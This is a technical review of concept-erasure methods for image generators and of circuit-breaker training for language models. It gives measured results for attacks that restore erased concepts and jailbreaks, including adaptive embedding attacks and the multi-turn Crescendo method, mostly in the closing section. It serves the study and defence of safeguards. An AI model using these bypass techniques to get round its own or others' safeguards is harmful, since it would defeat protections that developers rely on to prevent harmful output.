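The usual test of an erasure is to enter the concept's name and see whether the concept appears. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a different picture is weak evidence of erasure. Diffusion models produce coherent images even from meaningless strings of letters, so an edited model may no longer respond to the name but still be able to generate the concept.

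"When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?" distinguishes two ways an edit could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the model when it receives certain prompts, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely under any prompt, so the model produces something similar instead. The paper places UCE and both versions of ESD closer to avoidance, and gradient ascent and task vectors closer to removal.

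Some of their evidence comes from what replaces the concept as an edit gets stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors often settled on one consistent alternative, as if the prompt still steered the model toward the concept but the model could produce only its nearest neighbour. ESD's replacements varied more. The researchers acknowledge that this test can mislead, since an avoidance method may also produce a consistent replacement. Inputs found by search also recovered erased objects much more often after UCE and ESD-x than after gradient ascent. This result fits the distinction between avoidance and removal better, although a failed search does not prove that the model has lost the ability to generate the object.

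In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase a single word for nudity, then compared the noise predictions of the original and edited models for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed considerably for the word itself and a close synonym but much less for three looser terms, so the erasure did not cover the whole subject. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticises ESD for treating the target concept in isolation from related ones. *TRCE* reports that existing methods struggle when a prompt only implies the concept, for example through a metaphor.

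Removing an ability without harming others is harder because concepts share parts. A model that can draw benches, runners and snow may still be able to draw a sled from a description even if it no longer responds to the word. Preventing this could also damage its pictures of benches and skis. Lu and colleagues found that the more resistant methods generally did more harm to unrelated concepts.

### Training against inputs that still work

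Hardened methods follow the first edit with a search for inputs that make the edited model behave as the original did when given the concept's name. The developer trains the model against those inputs, then searches again. *Receler* (2023) used an early form of this loop to resist paraphrases and deliberate attacks. Later methods differ mainly in where they search and how they limit damage to the model's other outputs.

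RECE, by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, extends UCE. After the first edit, it looks for an embedding *c*′ whose output from the new matrices is as close as possible to the concept's old output. It minimises

Σ ‖*W c*′ − *W*₀ *c*‖² + λ ‖*c*′‖²,

where the sum covers all the edited matrices. In the UCE example above, the old output for "sled" was (1, 0). Ignoring the λ term, one embedding that restores it is 1.11 times the description's embedding minus 0.11 times that of "toy". The search therefore finds roughly the description that the first edit missed.

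RECE then erases *c*′ with the UCE formula and repeats the process, three times for unsafe concepts and once for artistic styles. Each search has an exact solution, so the procedure takes about three seconds. The λ term keeps the numbers in *c*′ small, which limits the change to the matrices, since erasing an embedding of zero would leave them unchanged. Gong and colleagues found that without this term, the model drew unrelated things poorly.

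RACE, from Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, searches only near the concept's name. It adds a small disturbance δ to the name's embedding, with no number in δ larger than a fixed limit, and adjusts δ until the edited model becomes good at predicting the noise in a picture of the concept. Earlier searches worked through many denoising steps, which made them too slow to repeat throughout training. Kim, Min and Yang found that a single step was enough to bring an erased concept back, so they could run a new search at every training step. RACE then uses the ESD objective, but trains the prediction for *c* + δ instead of *c*:

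‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *c* + δ) − {Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅) − η [Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *c*) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅)]}‖².

RACE extends the edit from one point in embedding space to a small region around it. An indirect description may have an embedding well outside that region, and RACE does not directly protect against descriptions that do.

Srivatsan and colleagues argue that repeated training creates a conflict between resisting a growing collection of inputs that bring the erased concept back and continuing to draw everything else well. Their method, STEREO, therefore separates the search for these inputs from the final edit. It first alternates between erasing the concept and finding an embedding that restores it, keeping each embedding it finds. It then discards the damaged model and edits the original once, using the whole collection.

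The final edit builds on a formula for combining several prompts:

Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅) + Σ ηⱼ [Φ(*z*ₜ, *p*ⱼ) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅)].

Each prompt *p*ⱼ has its own weight ηⱼ, which is positive for things the picture should contain and negative for things it should avoid. STEREO steers the model away from the embeddings its first stage found, and uses an anchor concept to preserve ordinary content. The protection still depends on that first search, because if it misses a whole group of indirect descriptions, the final edit has no examples of them.

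AEGIS, published in February 2026, changes the training target as well as the input. Li, Li and colleagues argue that a single word may lie far from the centre of the concept it names, so pushing the model away from that word leaves related expressions within reach. Their method runs two searches during training. One finds an input *c*\* that still brings the concept back, as in other hardened methods. The other adjusts an embedding *c*′ that is supposed to represent the centre of the concept. AEGIS then trains the prediction for *c*\* towards

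Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅) − η [Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *c*′) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅)].

This is the ESD target with *c*′ in place of the name. AEGIS finds *c*′ by making the original model's prediction for it resemble both the original and edited models' predictions for the name. The calculation uses no synonyms, so the idea that *c*′ lies at the centre of the concept is a hypothesis. It has some support, since using *c*′ as the target made the five nudity-related words harder to recover from the edited model's predictions.

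Many erasure methods protect unrelated concepts by training on examples of them. Li, Li and colleagues avoid this because a small collection cannot represent everything a generator can draw and might reintroduce the erased concept. Their method, AEGIS, instead penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones, and corrects training steps that would increase this distance.

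Suppose a model has only two weights, which training has moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the next erasure step would add (2, −1). The 2 would move the weights further in the direction they have already moved. At full strength, AEGIS's correction cancels the 2, so the step adds only (0, −1). AEGIS leaves a step unchanged if it doesn't lead further away from the original weights. The correction is weak at the beginning, when the model hasn't yet learned the erasure, and AEGIS adjusts its strength during training.

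Keeping the change to the weights small protects unrelated concepts only indirectly. A small change usually does less harm than a large one, but it could still damage a concept that depends heavily on the changed weights.

### Covering more than the concept's name

Other methods try to define the concept more broadly before erasing it. *SuMa* (2025) represents the concept as a subspace, a set of directions among the embeddings, and maps it onto a nearby subspace for something similar. In one example, it replaced garbage trucks with semi-trailer trucks. Choosing a similar replacement should require less change to the model than choosing an unrelated one.

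TICoE, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, published in April 2026, uses many phrases and also pictures. A language model first writes a range of phrases for the concept. At each training step, TICoE blends their embeddings *e*ᵢ into a new one:

*e* = Σ *w*ᵢ *e*ᵢ, with every *w*ᵢ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

The weights *w*ᵢ are random, so the model trains on many points between the phrases instead of a fixed list. For example, blending (1, 0) and (0, 1) with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives (0.7, 0.3). The weights cannot be negative, which keeps every blend within the range of the original phrases and prevents combinations that no longer represent the concept.

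The pictures come from an unedited generator. TICoE compresses each one, adds noise, and combines versions at full, three-quarter and half size, so that training covers both details and overall shape. Training then uses the blended text and combined picture in an objective like ESD's. Li, Xiong and colleagues use several sizes because simpler training with pictures can also suppress things that only look similar to the target, such as cameras when the target is a gun.

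The blends can cover only what lies between the phrases, so the choice of phrases matters. The published examples for "church", such as "gothic church" and "church tower", all contain the word "church". If the rest of the list does too, TICoE's text component covers variations on the name better than descriptions that avoid it. The pictures might help with those descriptions because they show the thing itself, but the model still receives the pictures together with the blended text.

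In October 2026, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, addressed a different problem, which is how much of a concept's meaning an edit should remove. Erasing Barack Obama should not damage pictures of Will Smith, for example, although the model associates both with "person" and "man". Their method changes the key and value matrices in cross-attention using two main losses:

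push = max(sim(*W c*, *W*₀ *c*) − *m*₁, 0)

pull = max(*m*₂ − sim(*W c*, *W*₀ *g*) / sim(*W*₀ *c*, *W*₀ *g*), 0).

Here *c* is the concept's name and *g* is a general term the developer chooses, such as "person". The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The push loss moves the name's output away from its old value until their similarity falls to *m*₁. The pull loss preserves a share *m*₂ of the name's original similarity to the general term.

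Setting the minimum similarity as a share of the original, instead of a fixed value, allows for concepts that start at different distances from the general term. In the researchers' example, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "professional" and "street performer" has 0.4. If *m*₂ is 0.8, their similarities must stay at or above 0.72 and 0.32. Two other losses keep the output for the general term and the prediction without a prompt close to their original values.

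These losses control what happens to the name's meaning but do not add other expressions to the training. Chatthee and colleagues do not optimise their method against attacks. They suggest using it for the final edit in a system such as STEREO, where a separate search would supply the inputs that still produce the concept.

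## Laboratory tests of whether erased concepts return

An edited image generator usually draws something else when a prompt names the erased concept. Researchers have tested whether it can still draw the concept by rewording the prompt, searching for unusual inputs, supplying half-finished pictures and briefly retraining the model. Anyone can reword a prompt, but the other tests mostly require a copy of the model. When one of those succeeds, it shows that the model has kept the ability, but not that an ordinary user could get the model to use it.

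### Bringing concepts back with learned embeddings

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* tested seven methods that appeared in the first nine months of 2023. The researchers suspected that the edits amounted to input filtering. Developers had mostly checked their methods with the erased concept's name and similar prompts, which are a small part of the inputs a model can receive.

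The researchers kept the edited weights fixed and searched for a new input embedding. A generator normally looks up an embedding for each word, but software can also adjust an embedding's numbers directly until it works like a name for whatever appears in a set of example pictures. The result is not a word, so nobody could type it into a prompt box. The search also requires the model's weights, knowledge of the erasure method, example pictures and a fair amount of computing power.

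The researchers erased ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and used an image classifier to count how often the edited models still drew them. They also erased the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and checked the results with a celebrity detector. The table shows how often the software recognised the erased concept. Two of the methods are new to this report. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw a substitute while protecting weights that matter for other subjects, and Forget-Me-Not weakens the cross-attention between the picture and the concept's name.

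| Erasure method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned embedding | Faces, by name | Faces, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Kumari and colleagues' anchor method | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
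| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Across the seven methods, average recognition of erased objects rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. For faces, the study reports a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, but its figures for the individual methods average 65.6% after the search.

Erased objects came back most fully with the last two methods in the table, which is unsurprising because these methods only steer the model during generation. The researchers had to adapt their search to cancel out the steering. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion resisted best, but it could change a picture's content entirely.

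Recovery also varied by object. After UCE, the search raised recognition of French horns from 0.4% to 99.4%, compared with 99.3% in the original model. After Forget-Me-Not, it recovered no churches. The edit may have destroyed the model's ability to draw churches, or this search may only have failed to recover it.

For artistic styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's real work. The average was 1.31 for the edited models and 3.7 with a learned embedding. For nudity, the researchers put the embedding in front of each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. The average number of exposed body parts that a detector found rose from 26 to 171, well above the 100 or so from the unedited model. The embedding therefore did more than undo the edit, probably because it added nudity to prompts that had not produced any before. This is good evidence that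 the edited models could still draw nudity, but a poor guide to how often they would do so from ordinary prompts.

### Did the search find the concept or teach it?

A learned embedding carries some information from the example pictures, so it might reintroduce a concept that the edit had removed. In that case, recovering the concept would not show that it had remained in the model after the edit.

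To check this, the researchers first compared concepts that are common in Stable Diffusion's training data with ones that are probably absent from it. They then trained two small models on handwritten digits, one on all ten and one with a digit left out. In both experiments, learned embeddings worked significantly worse for concepts that were missing, or probably missing, from the training data. An embedding can evidently supply part of a concept, but most of the ability to generate it has to be in the model already.

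They also took embeddings (lists of numbers) they had found in edited models and gave them to the original Stable Diffusion, which drew the erased concept too. The published example used Van Gogh's style. This result suggests that the edit had remapped the concept instead of removing it. If the same embedding produces Van Gogh's style in both models, the part of the network that turns it into his style has probably survived, and the edit has mainly changed how the model responds to his name.

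The transfer is not conclusive, however. Suppose an edit had destroyed a model's ability to draw sleds, and the search had found an embedding that produces something similar by combining a bench, two runners and snow. This embedding would also transfer, because the original model can draw those parts too. The experiment with the missing digit is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which concept the model lacked.

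### Avoidance and removal under several tests

Lu and colleagues tested their distinction between avoidance, in which an edit redirects the model, and removal, in which it makes pictures of the concept unlikely under any prompt. They erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then tried to bring each concept back in several independent ways.

Two of the tests search for an input that restores the erased concept. One learns an embedding, as before, and the other looks for text. A user could in principle type such text, but the search for it relies on the edited model's weights.

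Another test gives the edited model visual context. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps for a picture of the concept, and the edited model finishes the picture. A further test adds random noise after every step. If an edit only steers the picture away from a concept, the extra noise may let the picture drift back.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which shows accuracy on unrelated concepts.

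| Method | Name | Learned embedding | Text search | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
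| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods pass the test that uses the concept's name and differ only in the other columns. With a learned embedding, a model edited by UCE drew the erased concept almost as recognisably as it drew unrelated ones (71.2% and 75.0%). For STEREO, the figures were 6.3% and 52.8%. STEREO had damaged the model's other abilities, but that general damage cannot explain most of this gap.

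The gradient ascent result also weakens the objection that a learned embedding adds the concept to the model. If an embedding could add a whole concept to any model, the search should have worked on the gradient ascent model too, but it succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Part of the failure may be due to damage to that model, which also had trouble with unrelated concepts.

Resistance to one kind of search doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Text search recovered concepts erased by RECE 7.2% of the time, but a learned embedding recovered them 58.2% of the time.

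STEREO did worse when it received a more fully formed picture. It completed the erased concept in 3.2% of cases when the original model had run five steps and in 21.2% when it had run ten. The original model's steps don't explain this increase on their own, even though a picture's layout settles early, because the model edited by gradient ascent also took over after ten steps and completed the concept only 3.2% of the time. The two edited models were about equally good at drawing unrelated things, so the difference is probably not due to general quality. STEREO's training searches for embeddings that restore the concept, and it apparently gives less protection when the hint comes from the picture instead of the text.

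Lu and colleagues also hid part of a picture of each concept and had the models fill it in. A classifier then recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results from edited models, compared with 78% from the original. These figures are hard to interpret because the classifier saw the whole picture and could have recognised the concept from the part that was never hidden. A separate score, which measured how well the filled-in area alone matched the concept's name, was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The model edited with task vectors, which had resisted the learned embeddings, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

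The results for added noise are probably higher than a single attempt would give, because the researchers tried seven noise levels, ran the test several times and kept the picture closest to the concept. In a few cases, adding noise brought back a church that neither search had recovered, even after the concept had been erased with gradient ascent or STEREO.

For some of these models, the choice of sampler, an ordinary setting, also affected how often the erased concept returned. With a sampler that adds no noise while generating an image, they produced the concept close to 0% of the time. With two common samplers that add noise, the rate was about 13% for ESD-u, 17–18% for UCE and 20–21% for ESD-x. If the researchers again kept the best of several pictures, a user would see the concept less often. Even so, a developer who tests an edit with only one sampler could overestimate how well it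 works.

The study includes a mathematical argument that added noise gives an erased concept some chance of returning. The argument assumes that the edited model still contains a weak trace of the concept, but the experiment was meant to find out whether it does. The argument also doesn't show that the chance is large enough to matter.

### Prompts in ordinary words

Paraphrases come closest to what users type, and they require no access to the model's weights. *Receler* erased ten everyday concepts, such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck", one at a time. ChatGPT wrote 50 paraphrased prompts for each, including one for "airplane" that describes a stealth bomber over a desert. An object detector then checked the generated images for the erased concept.

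| Method | Erased concept, plain name | Erased concept, paraphrase | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 96.1% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| ESD | 17.1% | 39.9% | 75.9% |
| UCE | 17.1% | 42.4% | 81.6% |
| Receler | 14.9% | 17.6% | 82.1% |

ESD and UCE let through more than twice as many pictures when the prompt was a paraphrase. The true difference is slightly larger, because the paraphrases were harder for the original model to draw. Receler's rate rose by less than three percentage points.

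Results for individual concepts varied widely around the averages. When the erased concept was "automobile", paraphrases still produced cars 81.3% of the time after ESD, 79.3% after UCE and 62.0% after Receler. For "cat", the rates were 18.0%, 16.0% and 0.7%. Cars have many names that don't contain the word "automobile", which might explain part of the difference, but even the plain name produced a car in almost half the images.

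Much of Receler's resistance comes from training against inputs that bring the erased concept back. With neither this training nor the part of the method that limits side effects, paraphrases produced the concept 34.9% of the time. Adding the training reduced this to 20.9%. The training used learned embeddings, which no user could type, and no paraphrases, so its protection carried over to some inputs that users could type.

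Most of the published examples use a narrower name for the erased concept, such as "jet" or "stealth bomber" for an airplane. A model can connect these names with the concept more easily than it can infer a sled from "the toy the boy is playing with when his mother sends him away", so the test is better evidence about related names than about indirect descriptions.

Li and colleagues, who developed TICoE, also write that prompts with related meanings but different words can reactivate an erased concept, because a single word or fixed prompt does not cover the whole concept. They report that TICoE, which trains on blends of many phrases, removes concepts more precisely than earlier methods and does less harm to other content.

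*Receler* also reports results for the I2P prompts, which often do not name what they produce. After the researchers erased a list of inappropriate subjects, the share of images that detectors flagged fell from 48.9% to 32.8% with ESD, 31.3% with UCE and 27.0% with Receler. Even Receler prevented less than half of the flagged images, though some of the remaining flags must be false positives. Erasing only nudity worked better. The number of body parts that a detector found fell from 743 to 179 with UCE, 139 with ESD and 115 with Receler. "Violence" or "hate" can take many more visual forms than nudity, so an edit has more to cover.

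### Retraining an erased model

A person with a copy of the weights can also change them. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether brief retraining would restore concepts that ESD and UCE had erased. They used five artistic styles and the same ten objects as the 2023 study of learned embeddings.

One of their methods runs ESD's training in reverse for about 200 steps, moving the model towards the concept instead of away from it. The other is DreamBooth, a popular way to personalise a generator by teaching it to connect a rare word with a few example pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects.

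| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Reversed training restored the objects that ESD had erased to slightly above their original level. In a timing test on one object, with a single consumer graphics card, DreamBooth took about four minutes and reversed training took about six.

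These results show that the edits are easy to undo, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts had stayed in the model, because retraining supplies new information. DreamBooth uses pictures of the erased object. For reversed training, the notation leaves unclear whether the training target came from the edited model or the original one. It probably came from the original, because exaggerating the edited model's own response to the concept's name would push the picture further away from the concept. If so, reversed training gave the edited model information about the concept from the original model.

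The results for styles also suggest that retraining added something. Before erasure by ESD, the pictures had an average similarity of 0.219 to descriptions of the artists' styles. Erasure reduced this to 0.093, and reversed training brought it back to 0.217. DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, about three times the original level, so it must have done more than uncover what was left. Retraining made recognition worse in one case, that of golf balls, which had largely survived UCE at 68.5% but fell to 15% after DreamBooth.

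A better test would compare how quickly an edited model relearns a concept with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. If the edited model is much faster, some of the concept must have remained after the edit.

The source of the restored ability may not matter much to a developer who publishes an edited model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it in minutes. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers faces this problem only if it lets customers train the model.

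### AEGIS and the cost of stronger erasure

In February 2026, Li and colleagues tested their method AEGIS against automated searches for prompts that restore an erased concept. The table shows results for nudity under two of these searches. The first uses the edited model, while the second builds its prompts without it, so the second's success rate better indicates what an outsider could achieve. FID measures how much a collection of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference collection, and lower is better.

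| Method | Recovered, search using the edited model | Recovered, search without it | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 100% | 83.1% | 16.70 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 33.1% | 17.10 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 69.7% | 18.18 |
| RECE | 87.3% | 13.4% | 17.61 |
| Receler | 65.5% | 20.4% | 17.26 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 7.0% | 18.27 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 3.5% | 17.43 |

AEGIS had the lowest recovery rates and lost less quality than STEREO or ESD. Most of its advantage came from the training target meant to represent the centre of the concept. Without that target, a third search recovered nudity 52.1% of the time, compared with 8.5% with it.

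AEGIS did less well on other concepts. The strongest search recovered Van Gogh's style from AEGIS 36% of the time and churches 28%, compared with 48% and 42% from STEREO. Another method, Scissorhands, did almost as well on churches, at 32%, but its FID of 68 indicates that it badly damaged the model's other pictures.

Recovery rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same method and type of search. Receler's developers found that the search made without the edited model recovered nudity from Receler 1.1% of the time, while Li and colleagues measured 20.4%. The studies may have used different prompts, settings or thresholds for what counts as nudity. Rankings within a study are therefore more informative than exact percentages, although developers have more reason to tune their own method than their competitors'. Lu and colleagues' comparison is not independent either,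 because they include developers of ESD, UCE and the task-vector method.

### Damage to closely related concepts

FID can miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. It usually relies on captions from a general image collection, and TICoE's developers point out that most of those captions have little to do with the erased concept. A model that can no longer draw cameras after being edited to remove guns might still score well.

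In October 2026, Chatthee and colleagues measured preservation differently, by comparing pictures that the edited and original models made from the same prompts. They used a distance called CMMD, where lower is again better. The table gives their results for nudity, including how often the erased concept was recovered before any search and after each of two kinds of search.

| Method | No search | Text search | Learned embedding | CMMD (×1000) |
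|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26% | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 41% | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO, which trains on preferred images | 2% | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Chatthee and colleagues' method | 8% | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

The new method changed the model's other pictures least. It also resisted learned embeddings much better than ESD and UCE, but text search still recovered nudity 83% of the time. Text search had the least success against STEREO, but STEREO's CMMD was almost 100 times as high as theirs. In the AEGIS tests, STEREO's FID had been only slightly worse than the original model's, so how much an erasure method seems to harm other pictures depends heavily on the metric.

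The gap between 83% and 20% is surprising because a learned embedding is not restricted to real text. A possible explanation is that the text search worked on each prompt separately, while the embedding test may have used one embedding for many prompts. A developer who ran only the embedding test would have thought the edit much safer than it was.

The "no search" column is the most relevant to ordinary use. UCE failed on 41% of the unaltered test prompts and ESD on 26%, so these models produced nudity even without an optimised attack. But the prompts came from a benchmark for this kind of content, so the rate on everyday traffic would be much lower.

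*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) studied how erasing dog breeds and flowers harms similar concepts. Its method, NLCE, finds concepts similar to the target and strengthens them while suppressing the target. It then locates the parts of the picture that the target still influences and deletes the activations there, without retraining the model.

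The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased and remaining breeds when only the bluetick, a type of hound, was erased and when ten breeds were erased at once. The original model scores 100% in every column.

| Method | Bluetick | Other breeds | Ten erased breeds | Remaining breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.0% | 56.7% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 73.3% | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| ESD-x | 12.0% | 67.1% | 24.8% | 35.6% |
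| NLCE | 0.0% | 75.9% | 26.8% | 91.9% |

Removing a single breed with UCE reduced the model's accuracy on other breeds by over 40%, and removing ten left it almost unable to draw any breed recognisably. Yet UCE had preserved unrelated concepts better than any other method in Lu and colleagues' test, so an edit can leave unrelated concepts intact while ruining closely related ones.

NLCE preserved other breeds better when it erased ten than when it erased one, probably because the version for several concepts activates only the edits that match the prompt. It first checks which of the erased concepts appear there, using both the words and their embeddings. A prompt for another breed, such as a poodle, therefore leaves the model mostly unchanged. But erasure then depends on recognising the subject in the prompt, which a coded request is meant to prevent. If the check misses an indirect description,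 the edit stays off. The main experiments measured erasure and preservation, not recovery by paraphrase or search, so they do not show how often this would happen.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that NLCE sometimes fails to remove nudity completely at balanced settings. Stronger settings remove more nudity, but the pictures are lower in quality and match their prompts less closely.

### Tests on newer generators

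Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is far behind current generators. The few results for other models suggest that an edit that works well on one model will not necessarily work as well on another.

Li and colleagues repeated their tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and whose developers had filtered explicit images from its training data. AEGIS was still the best method they tested, but the strongest search recovered nudity 35.9% of the time, up from 12.1% on version 1.4. The rate rose from 36% to 40% for Van Gogh's style and from 28% to 34% for churches. Some weaker methods did slightly better on nudity than they had on version 1.4, perhaps because the filtered training data had left the model with less to erase. Li and colleagues suspect that concepts are more entangled in the newer model and so harder to remove separately, but they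 did not test this explanation directly.

Chatthee and colleagues ran a preliminary test on FLUX, a newer generator with a different architecture. They erased the concepts of Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse.

| Method | Erased concept still recognised | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33% | 268 |
| ESD | 0% | 1,512 |
| Chatthee and colleagues' method | 1% | 240 |

UCE failed to erase Mickey Mouse even when the prompt named him. ESD removed all three targets but also substantially changed Donald Duck. The new method removed nearly everything and did the least damage, so erasure by name can work on FLUX, a newer architecture. However, the test did not include paraphrases or searches. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method also looked effective until a text search recovered nudity 83% of the time.

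## Redirecting harmful representations in language models

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of requests and refusals, but the model may still answer a request worded unlike those examples. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed targeting the model's harmful output instead. The training changes the model's weights so that starting to write something harmful disrupts its internal calculations, and it produces a refusal or nonsense. Like concept erasure in image generators, this is a form of representation-level suppression.

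### The rerouting loss

The training uses two sets of text, one of harmful exchanges and the other of ordinary conversations and some refusals. It compares the representations of the model being trained with those of a frozen copy of the original model on the same text.

For a harmful text *x*, training minimises the rerouting loss

*L*ₛ = ReLU(cos(*r*₀(*x*), *r*(*x*))),

where *r*₀(*x*) is the frozen model's representation and *r*(*x*) is the trained model's. To find the cosine similarity of two vectors, multiply their matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together. ReLU replaces a negative result with zero.

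Suppose the original model represents a harmful answer as (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The table shows the loss for four representations the trained model might have instead.

| New representation | Cosine similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25/25 = −1 | 0 |

Training therefore rotates the representation until it is at right angles to the original, since rotating it further does not reduce the loss. The later layers then no longer receive the vector they would normally turn into a harmful answer.

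For harmless text, a second loss, *L*ᵣ = ‖*r*₀(*x*) − *r*(*x*)‖, penalises any movement at all. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*ₛ + α(*t*/2*T*) *L*ᵣ,

where α is a constant. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start, but by the last step the two count equally.

A model that already refuses harmful requests seldom produces the representations that this loss is meant to change. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the harmful requests from the training examples and kept the answers.

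### Why the wording should not matter

Zou and colleagues argue that the representation a model uses to produce harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it. If so, a developer doesn't have to anticipate every disguise and only needs training examples that cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. Users of the film site could ask its chatbot about the ending of *Citizen Kane* in endless ways, but any full answer has to reveal that Rosebud was the sled. A model also writes its answer in many steps, and an attacker has to keep it producing harmful output through all of them.

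The first results supported this argument. The researchers tested models on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful behaviours, both in plain form and with nine kinds of attack not used in training. Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model. The rate was 31.7% for a version of Mistral trained against one of the attacks. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. However, Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of ordinary user conversations, up from 2.2%.

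Another of their experiments shows that the training examples still matter. When they trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. A circuit breaker might therefore work for many wordings of a subject it was trained on and still miss a new subject. The researchers also limited their conclusions to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model answers.

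### Later tests of the same models

Some of the original attacks were too weak. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated a test that adjusts the input embeddings directly. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler raised these to 51.7% and 57.2% with a better search, and to 100% on both models by checking several answers to each request.

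Like the search for learned embeddings in image generators, this attack needs a copy of the weights, and Schwinn and Geisler consider it an unrealistic threat to a model that stays on a company's servers. The attack shows that the original test overstated the strength of circuit breakers. It does not show that they are worse than other defences, because it also succeeded every time against three models without them.

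In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench by adapting their attack to the defence. The 3.8% therefore measures how circuit breakers did against a fixed set of 2024 attacks, and is weak evidence of how they would do against a determined attacker.

### Gradual conversations

An indirect request can also be spread over several messages. Crescendo, a method of testing models, starts with harmless-looking questions and builds on the model's replies until it reaches a subject the model would refuse to discuss if asked directly. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Crescendo on Llama-3-8B and on the version that Zou and colleagues had fitted with circuit breakers.

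They chose ten harmful goals and ran 20 automated conversations per goal against each model. One language model wrote the user's messages for up to ten turns, and another judged whether the answers met the goal.

| Type of attack | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, average from Zou and colleagues | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Gradual conversation, from Bullwinkel and colleagues | 64.2% | 54.2% |

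Circuit breakers stopped nine-tenths of the single-turn attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about a sixth of those carried out over a conversation. The effect varied by goal. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

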